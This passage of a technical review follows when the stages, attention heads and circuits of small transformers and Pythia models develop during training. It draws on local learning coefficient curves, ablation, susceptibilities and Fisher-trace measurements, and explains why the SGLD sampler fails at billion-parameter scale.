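- In the third and fourth, the LLC falls by 12 and then 44. The model gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many weights in its normalisation layers shrink to zero.
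- In the fifth, the LLC rises by 3.6, and Hoogland and colleagues again found no significant change in behaviour or structure.

The same stages appeared in all five seeds, with very little variation. The first two boundaries are easy to see in the loss, unlike those of the language model. Measures based on curvature detected only one of the four internal boundaries.

Wang and colleagues asked whether the language model's boundaries depend on the text used to measure the LLC. They recomputed the full-model curve from the same checkpoints on children's stories, Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts from four fields, several human languages and computer code. Except on code, the curves looked like the original shifted up or down. The curve was highest for mathematics abstracts, followed by computer science, physics and economics. On code, the curve had a different shape, and the development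 of induction stood out more.

The two boundaries around LM3 are the least stable of the four internal boundaries. The LLC's fall during LM3 flattens out on children's stories, other languages and code. The fall is larger on scientific abstracts than in the original curve, and it continues further into LM4.

These curves show that the boundaries appear on more than one test set. But the curves all come from a single training run, so the repeat runs are still needed as evidence that training tends to produce the same stages.

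### What the full-model curve can miss

Hoogland and colleagues don't claim to have found every important change, because they expect only large developments, such as learning to use earlier text, to affect the LLC enough to have plateaus on either side. They present their two models as case studies, and say that other architectures, data or training settings could produce different stages. They show that changes in the LLC and in behaviour happen at about the same time, but not that either causes the other.

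The LLC's fall of 1.57 during LM3 remains unexplained. It is small compared with the earlier rises, but it is unlikely to be pure noise because the same stage appeared in all five seeds. Hoogland and colleagues also used the same random noise and batches of text at every checkpoint, which makes small differences between checkpoints easier to trust.

The Bayesian argument does little to explain LM3. Both the loss and the LLC fall during this stage, so by the formula above, the free energy is lower at the end than at the start for any number of samples. A Bayesian learner would have preferred the later weights all along, so the argument doesn't explain why the stage began only at step 6,500. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theory of such stages an open problem.

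They suggest that the fall may be related to interaction between heads. For example, two heads might come to do overlapping work, as in the $(u+v)^2$ example, which could lower the full-model LLC while each head's own LLC stayed the same. Nobody has shown that this happens in LM3. If it does, the boundary is a feature of the network as a whole, not of any single head.

### Phases in the predictions of larger models

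Estimating the LLC curve for the small language model took about 200 hours on a high-end GPU. Most work on larger models uses measures that need less compute, often calculated from the models' predictions alone.

The order of the first two stages holds up well at scale. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) studied more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, including the Pythia models. At each checkpoint, they correlated the probabilities that the model gave to tens of thousands of words in sentences with $n$-gram probabilities, which depend only on how often a word follows the previous $n-1$ words in the training data. The correlation peaked first for single-word frequencies, then for pairs, then for triples, and so on up to sequences of five. After each peak,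 the predictions moved away from the simpler statistics, and did so further in larger models.

These phases overlap, so they show the order of learning more than when each phase starts and ends. They also don't depend on attention heads. Michaelov and colleagues trained a transformer and two models with other architectures, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the word probabilities from all three correlated at 0.93 or higher, probably because the models share the same data and training objective. A transformer's heads and layers could therefore follow quite different schedules and still produce this sequence of phases. Michaelov and colleagues measured only outputs, so their results can't show whether this happens.

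Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured whether separately trained copies of a model make the same predictions. They used five seeds of each Pythia model from 14 million to 410 million weights. For two seeds with weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$, agreement in a context $s$ is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\Big[\sum_x p_\theta(x \mid s)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(x \mid s)}{p_{\theta'}(x \mid s)}\Big],$$

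where the sum runs over all possible next tokens $x$. It is zero if the copies agree perfectly and negative otherwise. Averaged over 4,662 contexts, it gave four phases:

1. Until about step 16, all copies give nearly equal probability to every token, and agreement barely changes.
2. From step 16 to 256, agreement rises sharply as the copies learn how common each token is.
3. From step 256 to 2,000, agreement falls sharply as they start using context, each in its own way.
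4. After step 2,000, agreement slowly recovers in the larger models but hardly at all in the smallest.

The loss falls throughout, so the copies improve even while they agree less with each other. The average also hides large differences between kinds of words. Copies come to agree on frequent words and function words such as "the", but on rare words they agree less at the end of training than at the start. So even a measure of the whole model's output can mix several schedules. Fehlauer and colleagues did not measure heads or layers. Their curve also describes a group of training runs, so a boundary in it need not match one inside any single network.

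### Phases in representations and weights

Other researchers have looked inside larger models. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, took the vector at the last token of each of many texts and measured how many directions these vectors spread over. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$, the effective rank is

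$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

The effective rank equals $k$ when the variance is spread evenly over $k$ directions. In Pythia models and in OLMo-2, another family of open models, the effective rank dropped quickly, then grew two- to threefold, and then shrank again. During the growth phase, Pythia's predictions increasingly matched the statistics of short sequences in the training data. Most of the improvement on factual questions came in the last phase. Li and colleagues say that this evidence is mainly correlational, and that the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model may go through further rounds of growth and shrinkage late in training.

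They also repeated the measurement at intermediate layers and found the same three phases, which they take as a sign of a change across the whole model. Of these results, this is the closest to a test of whether layers change together, but it is a weak test because the residual stream is a running sum, so a change in the early layers alone would also show up in the later vectors. To find out whether the layers share a schedule, a researcher would have to measure each layer's weights or what it adds to the sum.

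Li and colleagues also reproduced the three phases in a toy model with one linear map that produces a representation and another that turns it into predictions. The toy model needs only that some tokens are much more common than others and that the representation has fewer dimensions than there are tokens. When they removed either condition, the final shrinking phase disappeared. Language models meet both conditions. As with the $n$-gram phases, this suggests a cause that acts on the whole network, regardless of what individual heads are doing.

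Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, use a different description of the same kind of vectors and interpret the training of Pythia-1.4B as a single phase transition. They tracked two quantities from layer to layer. The first is how far a document's average vector lies from that of other documents, relative to the spread within the document. The second is how many directions that spread covers. In eight trained models, both quantities settled into a narrow range within the first few layers, while in networks with random weights they mostly drifted away from it. In their interpretation, the transition occurs when the layers begin to pull documents towards this range. Song and colleagues measured every layer but fitted one rule to all of them, assuming that layers acting on the same state have similar effects. This assumption excludes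 the differences between layers that would be evidence of separate schedules.

*Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) measures massive activations separately in each layer. These are a few values inside a model that are far larger than the rest. In Pythia models of every size from 14 million to 12 billion weights, they grew quickly over the first 60,000 steps and then declined, but mainly in early and late layers. The paper suggests that training has two stages. But if some layers lack the turning point, it doesn't mark a new stage for every part of the network. The activations in a layer also depend on the layers before it, so measuring each layer separately doesn't isolate its own development.

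Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) produced the largest set of repeat runs in *PolyPythias*. They trained 45 new Pythia models, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million weights. They tested how well simple classifiers could read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' vectors. Scores began to improve around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000. The researchers call this period the initial learning phase and steps 10,000 to 100,000 the critical phase. The classifiers used a learned mixture of all layers, so each checkpoint got one score for the whole network.

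They also divided training using the weights. For each checkpoint, they computed summary statistics such as the overall size and variance of the weights. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a fixed number of states. They used five states for every model size, and nearly all runs passed through them in order. In the 14-million-weight model, the four transitions came at about steps 5,000, 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000, with little variation between seeds. (One passage in the paper places the first three transitions before step 10,000, but the reported dates don't fit this.)

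This consistency is weaker evidence for stages than it may seem. The transitions are almost evenly spaced, about 35,000 steps apart. If the weights simply drifted at a steady rate, a method that had to use five states would probably cut the drift into roughly equal pieces at similar steps for every seed. The method was more useful for finding runs that went wrong. Two of the ten largest models had sudden jumps in their loss, and these were the only runs that returned to an earlier state.

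### Do the boundaries match?

Most of these studies used Pythia models, so their results can be compared directly:

| Measure | Boundaries in Pythia, in training steps | Separate values for components? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with $n$-grams (Michaelov and colleagues) | Overlapping peaks | No |
| Agreement between seeds (Fehlauer and colleagues) | 16; 256; 2,000 | No |
| Task accuracy and linguistic information (van der Wal and colleagues) | 1,000; 10,000; 100,000 | No |
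| Weight statistics, 160-million-weight model (van der Wal and colleagues) | 2,000; 18,000; 61,000; 100,000 | No |
| Effective rank (Li and colleagues) | End of the initial drop; later peak | By layer, but each includes earlier layers' output |
| Path through the layers (Song and colleagues) | One transition | By layer, then pooled |
| Massive activations (*Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*) | About 60,000 | By layer |

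The number of phases depends on the measure, and even similar measures can give different results. Fehlauer and colleagues found that agreement between seeds peaked around step 256. Van der Wal and colleagues, who compared seeds by their answers to multiple-choice questions, found a peak around step 1,000. They suspect the models agreed so well early on partly because they all picked the same wrong default answers.

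In Pythia, several boundaries fall between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. Accuracy rises above chance, runs with different seeds stop diverging, and the models become much better at using earlier text, which suggests that induction heads are forming. This interval is the best candidate in Pythia for a boundary shared by the whole network.

But the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also peaks at around step 2,000, after a gradual warm-up. Van der Wal and colleagues found that how fast representations change roughly follows the learning rate. The initial drop in effective rank that Li and colleagues observed also coincides with the warm-up, and Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the warm-up may have distorted their early phases. Because the learning rate affects every component, it could make their curves change direction at the same time even if the components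 don't depend on each other. Training the same models with a longer warm-up would show which of these boundaries move with it.

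## When do the individual heads of a small language model develop?

Measures of a whole model can't show whether its parts change together, so Wang and colleagues measured all 16 attention heads of the 3-million-weight model with stages LM1 to LM5 over the same training run. Many heads change direction near a boundary between the whole model's stages, but others don't. In the clearest case, two heads that do nearly the same job formed several thousand steps apart.

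### What the 16 heads do

Wang and colleagues number layers and heads from zero, so 1:6 is head 6 in the second of the two layers. They identified what each head does without using the LLC. They replaced the head's output with its average, found the 1,000 predictions that worsened most in a sample of the training text, and checked what kind of pattern each prediction completed.

| Heads | Type | What they help to predict at the end of training |
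|---|---|---|
| 0:1, 0:4 | Previous-token | Repeated sequences, especially names and dates |
| 0:5 | Current-token | Unclear; it attends almost entirely to the current token |
| 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6 | Multigram | Common phrases, such as "Chamber of Commerce" |
| 0:7 | Multigram | Closing brackets, including nested ones |
| 1:0, 1:1, 1:2, 1:4 | Multigram | Common phrases, such as "years ago" and "prevent … from" |
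| 1:3, 1:5 | Multigram | Second halves of pairs: "neither … nor" (1:3), brackets and quotation marks (1:5) |
| 1:6, 1:7 | Induction | Repeated sequences |

A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, usually three or four, possibly with gaps. Eleven heads count as multigram heads, partly because the category includes every head that doesn't fit another type. The labels describe some heads better than others. Of the predictions that worsened most without head 1:5, 98% completed a bracket or similar pair. The figure for head 0:7 was only 23%, and its label is based partly on reading the examples by hand.

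### Curves that start alike and drift apart

The heads' weight-restricted LLC curves look similar early in training, then separate into distinct shapes. Wang and colleagues associate a rising curve with a head that is specialising quickly, and a falling curve with a head that is refining what it has learned.

To see whether the curves' shapes match the heads' jobs, they clustered the curves with four algorithms, one layer at a time. They represented each head by its curve on the training mix followed by its curve on code.

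In layer 1, three of the four algorithms separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads when set to find two groups. When set to find four, three algorithms also paired 1:3 with 1:5, the two heads that complete brackets and other pairs. In layer 0, all four algorithms put the five multigram heads in one group and the previous-token and current-token heads in another. When set to find three groups, two algorithms recovered the three types exactly, while the other two split the multigram heads.

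So a head's curve carries information about its job. But the match depends on the number of groups, which Wang and colleagues chose by eye. Standard scores of clustering quality were little help with only eight heads per layer.

The clusters are weaker evidence about timing, because two curves can be in the same group just for reaching similar heights. One of the algorithms, dynamic time warping, also stretches and compresses the time axis to line curves up. Heads in the same group can therefore go through the same change at different steps.

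### Which heads turn at the network's boundaries?

The whole-network curve has stage boundaries at about steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. If the heads developed on the same schedule, their own curves would peak, dip or flatten near those steps. The table lists the turning points that Wang and colleagues describe. Some come from ablation or from the LLC on other data, because no single measure shows every head clearly.

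| Heads | Measure | Turning point | At a whole-network boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multigram heads, both layers | LLC on the training mix | Starts to fall after LM2 | Probably, near step 6,500 |
| Multigram heads, layer 0 | LLC against a one-layer model | Starts to fall in LM3 | Yes, near step 6,500 |
| Multigram heads, layer 1 | LLC against a one-layer model | Rises in LM3, starts to fall in LM5 | Possibly, near step 17,000 |
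| 0:1 and 0:4 | Damage from ablation | Rises during LM4 | Possibly, near step 8,500 |
| 0:5 | Damage from ablation | Rises from late LM2, peaks during LM4 | No |
| 1:6 and 1:7 | LLC on code | Two peaks, several thousand steps apart | Not at the same one |

The boundary at the end of LM2 has the most support, since the curves of 11 of the 16 heads appear to reverse direction then. Wang and colleagues trained three more copies of the model from different seeds, and the multigram heads' curves began to fall after LM2 in every run.

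In some of these runs, however, the whole-network LLC never fell, so there was no LM3 stage, even though most of the head curves changed direction. A rise in other components may have cancelled the heads' fall, or the heads may have come to overlap less. The head curves alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The missing stage is also hard to reconcile with the repeat runs of Hoogland and colleagues, who found stages LM1 to LM4 in all five seeds. The two studies used slightly different sampling settings, which may explain the disagreement. Either way, the fall in the multigram heads' curves looks more reliable than the fall in the network's curve.

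Head 0:5 is the clearest exception to the shared schedule. The damage from removing it peaks in the middle of LM4. Towards the end of LM4, the layer-1 multigram heads also become much better able to read its output, but this ability weakens just as sharply early in LM5. Wang and colleagues don't fully understand what the head does.

Head 0:0 is the first-layer head that stood out under ablation. Around step 8,500, it attends to single spaces throughout the preceding text. It becomes an ordinary multigram head only in LM5.

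### Two induction heads, several thousand steps apart

Comparing when heads of different types develop is risky if the dates come from different measures. Heads 1:6 and 1:7 allow a fairer comparison because both are induction heads in the same layer, and they finish training with nearly identical LLCs on the training mix.

When measured on code, head 1:6 ends with a significantly higher LLC than head 1:7, which led Wang and colleagues to predict that 1:6 specialises in patterns common in code. Ablation supported this, because the model's predictions that depend most on 1:6 involve more punctuation and special characters than those that depend on 1:7.

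The code curves also differ in timing. The curve for 1:6 reaches both its peak and its inflection point, where it changes the direction it bends, several thousand steps later than the curve for 1:7.

A peak in an LLC curve need not mean that a head has just formed, so Wang and colleagues compared the dates with the model's behaviour. They used the in-context learning score, which is Olsson and colleagues' comparison of the losses at the 500th and 50th tokens. It drops as a model gets better at using earlier text. They made three comparisons:

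1. With 1:6 replaced by its average output, 1:7 is the only working induction head. The score drops around the peak in 1:7's code curve.
2. With 1:7 replaced instead, the score drops several thousand steps later, around the peak in 1:6's code curve.
3. With both heads working, the score stops dropping at the critical point of a third curve, the LLC on code for the weights of both heads together.

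Measuring heads 1:7, 1:6 and the two combined therefore gives three different dates. Only the combined date matches the point where the full model finishes improving. LM4 lasts about 8,500 steps, long enough to contain two events several thousand steps apart that look like one stage on the whole-network curve.

Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so a need for 1:7's output can't explain why head 1:6 formed later. Wang and colleagues don't test what caused the delay. Head 1:7 may already have handled most repeated sequences, leaving less for 1:6 to improve, or the patterns that 1:6 specialises in may take longer to learn. Singh and colleagues found that heads in the same layer can change one another's timing, so 1:6 might have formed at a different step if 1:7 had been absent from the start.

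The Hessian trace on the training mix gives a different order, because it peaks later for head 1:7 than for the other layer-1 heads. But the trace for head 1:6 has two peaks, and it is unclear whether the second is real or noise.

The code LLC and the ablation test are better evidence, partly because they work so differently. Compensation between heads probably doesn't explain the gap. If 1:6 made up for the loss of 1:7 during the ablation test, 1:6 would seem to work earlier than it did, which would shrink the gap.

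### Sequences that move from one layer to the next

The multigram heads develop at different times for another reason. Heads in layer 0 first store simple sequences, then lose some of those sequences and start to support heads in layer 1.

Wang and colleagues measured each head's LLC against a one-layer transformer, which can learn only fairly simple sequences. The values were similar to those on ordinary text at first, but fell below them from around LM3. The drop was largest for the previous-token, current-token and induction heads, and for the layer-0 multigram heads. Most of these heads were developing new functions, so a weaker link to simple sequences made sense. The drop in the layer-0 multigram heads was surprising, because ablation showed that they mainly helped to predict multigrams throughout training.

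Ablations at step 8,500 and at the end of training show which sequences moved:

- At step 8,500, 0:0 helps to predict "ago" in phrases such as "years ago", and 1:0 seems to play no part. By the end, 1:0 has this role. Head 0:0 helps with "ago" only at the end of a word, as in "Santiago" or "archipelago".
- At step 8,500, 0:7 helps to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transformation". By the end, these are no longer among the predictions that it affects most, and many of those that are involve closing brackets.
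- Head 0:7 also helps at first to complete "than" in comparisons that begin with "more". Later, 1:1 does this.

Removing 1:0 alone does damage, so the role of storing "ago" has at least partly moved there from 0:0. If 0:0 still stored "ago" and each head fully backed up the other, removing either one alone would do no damage. The two checkpoints are more than 40,000 steps apart, so they don't show when the role moved or which head changed first.

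To find out what the layer-0 heads do after this change, Wang and colleagues used path patching, which disables one route through a network and leaves the others intact. They tested whether 1:5 needs the layer-0 multigram heads to close brackets in artificial sentences:

1. Run the model with the outputs of the layer-0 multigram heads replaced by their averages, and save the output of 1:5.
2. Run the model normally, but insert the saved output of 1:5.
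3. Compare the loss on the closing bracket with the loss in a normal run.

In the second run, the rest of the network still receives the normal output of the layer-0 heads, so any extra loss must come from information that no longer reaches head 1:5.

The effect of patching depends on the kind of bracket. When a quotation sits inside parentheses, the quotation mark has to close before the parenthesis. On these nested sentences, patching begins to raise the loss at about the time the layer-0 heads seem to change roles. On sentences with plain parentheses, patching does some harm during LM4 but has little effect by the end of training. By then, head 1:5 relies on layer 0 mainly for the harder, nested sentences.

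The heads' weights also point to coordination between the layers. K-composition measures how strongly the keys of a later head depend on the directions in which an earlier head writes:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}\,W_{OV}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_F}.$$

Here $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key weights of the later head, $W_{OV}$ combines the output and value weights of the earlier head, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score between the multigram heads of the two layers falls during LM2 and starts to rise in LM4. Over the same period, the score between layer-0 multigram heads and the induction heads starts to fall. The scores between one layer-0 multigram head and the different layer-1 multigram heads move closely together.

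Wang and colleagues call this coordination the multigram circuit. The composition scores cover all the multigram heads, but they show only that a layer-1 head is well placed to use a layer-0 head's output. Path patching shows that this output matters, but only for head 1:5 on one artificial task. Jesse Hoogland, who worked on the study, said in an interview with Filan (*Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*) that the circuit seemed just as fundamental as the induction circuit, but that the team still didn't fully understand the model.

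This development spans stages LM3 to LM5. The layer-0 heads begin to lose simple sequences in LM3, their composition with layer 1 starts to rise in LM4, and the layer-1 heads' link to simple sequences weakens in LM5. Hoogland and colleagues had matched LM3 and LM4 to the induction circuit, so at least two circuits are developing during those stages. More also changes in LM5, the final stage, than the whole-network measurements suggested.

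### How the induction circuit grows as a group

The studies above label heads by attention patterns and ablation. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead recovered the same model's induction circuit by looking for heads that respond similarly to the same tokens.

Their measure is called a susceptibility. For a head $C$ and a token $y$ that follows the text $x$, it is

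$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\,\text{Cov}\big(\Delta L_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L\big),$$

where $\Delta L_C$ is the change in average loss when only the head's own weights move, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that one token and $L$ is the average loss. The covariance runs over small random changes to the weights, drawn much as they are for the LLC. If changes to the head that raise the average loss also tend to make $y$ less likely, the susceptibility is usually negative, and Baker and colleagues say that the head expresses this continuation. If such changes make $y$ more likely, they say that the head suppresses it.

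Susceptibilities are closely related to the head curves. A head's susceptibility to a token is roughly proportional to how fast its weight-restricted LLC would change if that token became more common in the data.

Baker and colleagues computed the susceptibility of every head to 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. They then ran a principal component analysis on each layer to find the main directions in which the heads' responses vary. The first direction explained 95% of the variation in layer 0 and 99% in layer 1. All heads contributed to it about equally, so it doesn't separate them into groups.

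The second direction explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads by type. The previous-token, current-token and induction heads (0:1, 0:4, 0:5, 1:6 and 1:7) had one sign, and all the others had the opposite sign. The same grouping by type appeared in all four training runs, although the heads that filled each role differed between runs.

This is good evidence that the heads belong together, because the method doesn't use their attention patterns. The evidence for a link between the layers is less direct, because Baker and colleagues analysed each layer separately. The two results match in that both contrast repeated sequences with word endings. The group also includes head 0:5, which isn't part of the textbook induction circuit. Heads 1:6 and 1:7 belong to the same group but formed thousands of steps apart, so heads that share a function can develop at different times.

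*Embryology of a Language Model* applies the same measure across training to the heads of both layers together. A single direction shared by all heads explains 98.8% of the variation in their responses at step 900 and 95.2% at the end of training. The heads become more distinct, as their LLC curves also show, but they still share most of their response to any given token.

When the induction circuit appears to grow depends on the measure. The average susceptibility to repeated sequences is small until around step 2,000, then rises slowly, and starts rising faster sometime before step 10,000. K-composition between the previous-token and induction heads also grows gradually from around step 2,000, and its slope changes suddenly near step 8,500. The in-context learning score and attention to the correct earlier token change mostly in LM4. The circuit therefore starts growing thousands of steps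 before the boundary at step 8,500, where its pace of growth changes.

The study also maps tokens, placing them close together if the heads respond to them in similar ways. At step 9,000, repeated sequences are mixed in with other tokens. By step 17,500, they form a distinct band. The maps make this change easy to see, but they can't test the stage boundaries, because the checkpoints were chosen to fall at the ends of stages. The average susceptibilities were measured throughout training, so they are better for dating the change.

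The maps also show a development that may not belong to any one head. The heads' responses to spaces begin to change around step 1,000. By step 9,000, spaces that follow other spaces form a separate cluster, and by the end of training they are roughly ordered by how many spaces come before them. The model seems to have learned to count spaces, possibly with many heads at once. If so, following heads one at a time could miss the development or split it into changes too small to notice.

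### What carries over to other runs and models

The types of head vary less between training runs than their numbers or positions. In the four runs that Wang and colleagues compared, every model had one current-token head. Two of the models also had one previous-token head and one induction head, while the other two had two of each.

The shapes of the curves mostly carried over to the new runs too. Wang and colleagues used the clusters fitted to the original run to sort the heads of the three new runs. In layer 1, the two-group clustering picked out exactly the induction heads in all three runs. In layer 0, it separated the previous-token and current-token heads from the multigram heads in two runs but not in the third.

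There is much less evidence for the gap between the times when the two induction heads form. Only one of the new runs has two induction heads, and Wang and colleagues report the gap only for the original run. That run shows that similar heads can form thousands of steps apart, but not how often they do.

The model's design may also exaggerate some effects. It has no MLPs, so its attention heads have to store common sequences that MLPs might store in an ordinary transformer. The transfer of sequences from layer 0 to layer 1 could look quite different if there were MLPs between the heads. With only two layers, the model also cannot form longer chains in which one head depends on a second that depends on a third. The tokeniser often treats spaces as separate tokens, which probably makes counting spaces more important than it would be in other models.

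Wang and colleagues also tested one larger model with MLPs, the 70-million-weight version of Pythia. They compared each head's LLC on code with its LLC on the training mix. The comparison singled out the model's only previous-token head and, with one exception, distinguished the induction heads in the next layer from their neighbours. This suggests that the method can identify the parts of an induction circuit in an ordinary transformer, but the comparison doesn't test whether similar heads in such a model form at different times.

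The measurement also takes more compute for larger models. Each head needs its own set of random weight changes at every checkpoint, so the total compute grows with both the number of heads and the compute needed to run the model.

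## Do the components of a billion-parameter model keep separate schedules?

The components of Pythia-1B partly keep separate schedules. Ji and colleagues measured all 144 of its heads and MLPs at all 154 checkpoints. They found that the sensitivity of the model's predictions to small changes in a component's weights follows a similar course over training for nearly every component, while the damage from removing a component follows a course that differs more between components. The study didn't look for stage boundaries, so it is only indirect evidence of separate schedules.

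### A task with a known solution

To check whether a component's curve reflects its role, researchers need to know the role from another source. Ji and colleagues used bracket matching for this. The model reads a string with four kinds of brackets, nested up to 16 deep. Wherever the next token is a closing bracket, the model should predict the partner of the most recent bracket still open. A simple algorithm solves the task with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing the top one at each closing bracket. This gives the correct nesting depth and bracket type at every position.

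Pythia-1B is only moderately good at predicting the right closing bracket. At the end of training, this bracket is its top prediction at 59.5% of the scored positions. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the right one first 86% of the time.

Ji and colleagues identified the circuit only by intervening on the model, without measuring the loss landscape. They set each component's output to zero, then started from a heavily ablated model and restored components until it recovered 80% of its original score. The score is the difference between the logits (the raw outputs that the model converts into probabilities) of the correct closing bracket and an incorrect one. They assigned roles to 26 components, partly by path patching and partly with probes, which are linear maps fitted to read a quantity from the residual stream.

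| Step of the computation | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current token | Layer-0 MLP and all eight layer-0 heads |
| Update the stack | MLPs of layers 1 to 5; heads L1H1, L2H1, L2H5 |
| Read the required bracket type | Heads L7H2, L7H4, L7H5, L9H4, L14H1 |
| Turn the type into a closing bracket | Layer-11 MLP |
| Shape the final prediction | MLPs of layers 13 to 15 |

L7H2 is head 2 of layer 7, counting from zero.

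The best evidence for these roles comes from strings that Ji and colleagues did not use to find the circuit. They removed 24 directions that encode the stack from the outputs of the components that update it, and accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. The account is incomplete, though, because the model kept about 76% of its score when 24 components could write only along the directions they had identified.

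The information that the circuit needs becomes available at different times. On strings with two kinds of brackets, a probe at layer 2 explains 86% of the variance in nesting depth even when the network's weights are random. For the distance back to the bracket that needs closing, the probe explains 3% of the variance at the start of training, 56% by step 2,000 and 68% at the end. A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

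### Why the usual sampler fails at this scale

Wang and colleagues estimated each head's LLC with SGLD, a sampler that takes noisy gradient steps around a checkpoint. Ji and colleagues tested SGLD on five components and on the full Pythia-1B model at four checkpoints, using standard settings from the software library for these estimates. At the smaller of two step sizes, the typical weight moved about three times the typical size of weights in its matrix. None of the 48 chains ended at weights that gave nearly the same predictions as the checkpoint.

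The settings explain why. With a step size of $\eta = 10^{-5}$, 160 steps of noise move each weight by about $\sqrt{160\eta} = 0.04$, which is larger than a typical weight in this model. Each step also pulls the weight back by a fraction $\eta\gamma/2$ of its displacement, but at $\gamma = 100$ that fraction is 0.0005, so the pull has little effect over the whole chain.

The gradient was weak compared with the noise but still strong enough to fine-tune the model on the sampled text, so the loss often fell below the checkpoint's loss. A true LLC can't be negative, but with the smaller step size, at least 21 of the 24 estimates were negative at each of the two temperature settings. The median at one of those settings was −172.

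A stronger pull doesn't solve the problem. $\gamma$ would have to be about 700,000 to keep the chains close enough. The pull would then far outweigh the gradient, and the chain would produce random noise around the checkpoint whatever the loss was.

Ji and colleagues didn't test the 3-million-weight model, so they haven't shown that its LLC curves have the same problem. The settings were also very different. Wang and colleagues used $\gamma = 200$ and a step size of 0.001, the same step size that Hoogland and colleagues used for the full model. With Wang and colleagues' settings, each step pulled the weights back by 10% of their displacement. By the same arithmetic, noise alone would spread each weight by at most about 0.07. That isn't obviously small, so it would be worth checking how much it changes the small model's predictions. But the estimates for single heads agreed with ablation in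 many respects, which would be surprising if they were mostly noise.

The criticism also applies only to plain SGLD. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which Ji and colleagues cite for LLC estimates on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, uses a preconditioned version that adapts the step size to each weight. *From Global to Local* (2025) compares the two versions on single attention heads. The preconditioned sampler gave more consistent curves over a range of step sizes and failed visibly when the steps were too large, whereas plain SGLD could give wrong results that looked plausible. Neither result shows that preconditioning would preserve Pythia-1B's predictions.

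Ji and colleagues instead moved one component's weights a short distance in random directions. A move passed only if the model's predictions, loss and accuracy barely changed. When they moved the weights by 2.5% of their typical size, all 256 moves passed for 99.96% of the component–checkpoint pairs tested. At that distance, the rise in loss matched a quadratic approximation to within 0.04%. So very close to a checkpoint, curvature accounts for nearly everything that an LLC estimate could detect.

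### Four measurements of each component

All four main measurements use the divergence between the original model's predictions and the altered model's:

| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect | How far the predictions move when the component's output is set to zero |
| Fisher trace | How steeply the divergence rises, added up over all directions in the component's weights |
| Gain Fisher | How steeply it rises when the component's whole output is made slightly stronger or weaker |
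| Large-temperature count | Roughly half the number of weight directions whose steepness exceeds a threshold |

The count is the LLC estimate for a quadratic loss. Each direction with curvature $\mu$ adds $\tfrac{1}{2}s\mu/(1+s\mu)$ to it, where $s = n\beta/\gamma$. "Large temperature" here means a large inverse temperature, which makes $s$ large. Ji and colleagues used $s = 10^6$.

The count depends on $s$, a threshold that the researcher chooses. Raising $s$ tenfold around the chosen value roughly quadruples the count. The count never levels off as $s$ grows, so it isn't the exact LLC.

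### A trend that most components share

Ji and colleagues ranked the checkpoints by each component's Fisher trace, then correlated the rankings for each pair of components. The median correlation was 0.91, compared with only 0.47 for ablation effects. The typical Fisher trace fell by a factor of 9.4, then rose again late in training.

Ji and colleagues correlated changes in each component's Fisher trace with changes in its ablation effect between neighbouring checkpoints, after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The median correlation was 0.51, and 97% of components had a positive correlation.

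But the match mostly reflects a trend shared across components. Replacing each component's ablation curve with the median curve of all components still gave a correlation of 0.50. With the curve of a randomly chosen other component, the correlation dropped to 0.26. For 82% of components, the component's own curve matched better than a typical substitute, so some of the match is specific to the component.

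Components can share a trend without going through transitions at the same time. Two curves that rise throughout training have a rank correlation of 1 even if one rises mostly before step 5,000 and the other mostly after step 100,000. The lower correlation for ablation doesn't prove that components transition separately, since noise also reduces correlations.

To compare transitions, one has to find where each curve turns. Ji and colleagues list the Fisher trace for seven components at steps 0, 512, 2,000, 8,000, 32,000 and 143,000, both in fixed units (relative to the weights' final size) and in current units (relative to their size at that checkpoint). The lowest of the six values comes at these steps:

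| Component | Fixed units | Current units |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-0 MLP | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| L0H0 | 8,000 | 512 |
| L0H2 | 32,000 | 512 or 2,000 |
| Layer-2 MLP | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| L7H4 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Layer-11 MLP | 8,000 | 512 |
| L14H1 | 2,000 | 0 or 512 |

The components reach their low points at different times in both columns, which is modest evidence that they develop at different times within the shared trend. But every low point comes earlier in current units, so the dates partly reflect how fast the weights grow.

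Even the direction of the trend depends on the units. In fixed units, five of the seven traces end lower than they started, while in current units six end higher. A given change in fixed units means the same thing at every checkpoint, which is a good reason to use them. But a boundary that appears in only one set of units would be poor evidence of a new stage.

These six checkpoints are too far apart to date any boundary. The full measurements cover all 154 checkpoints, so it is possible to run a search like the one Hoogland and colleagues ran on the small model. The search would have to place boundaries on each component's curve separately and then compare their dates.

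### What is specific to a component

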